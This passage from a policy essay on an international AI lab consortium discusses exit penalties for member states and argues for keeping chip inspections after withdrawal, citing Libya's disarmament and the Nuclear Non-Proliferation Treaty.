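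Libya shows both the appeal and the weakness of such a deal. The United States lifted most of its sanctions within a year of Libya's disclosure. But in 2011, NATO air strikes helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi, and North Korea's government said that the West had disarmed Libya in order to attack it. A lab that promises to limit its own penalties still can't guarantee that a member's disclosure will never be used against that member in another dispute.

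Inspection should continue after a member withdraws. If it stopped, a state could leave openly and then work in secret, and the others would have to treat every exit as the start of a race. With inspectors still in place, the others could safely let a member leave peacefully with a light penalty. The lab could treat a refusal to admit inspectors as defection unless an independent panel accepted the reason. Inspection is much milder than making the departing state surrender its chips, but it still counts as part of the exit penalty. If avoiding inspection is worth 15 to a state, the other exit penalties in the example should total no more than 25.

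Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state's main inspection agreement lasts only as long as its membership. In 2009 the UN Security Council urged countries that export nuclear equipment to require that inspections of it continue even if the buyer ends its inspection agreement. A lab's members could put a similar condition in their chip contracts, so that inspectors would keep access for as long as the chips were in use. A country that makes its own chips would have to accept inspection in the founding treaty instead.
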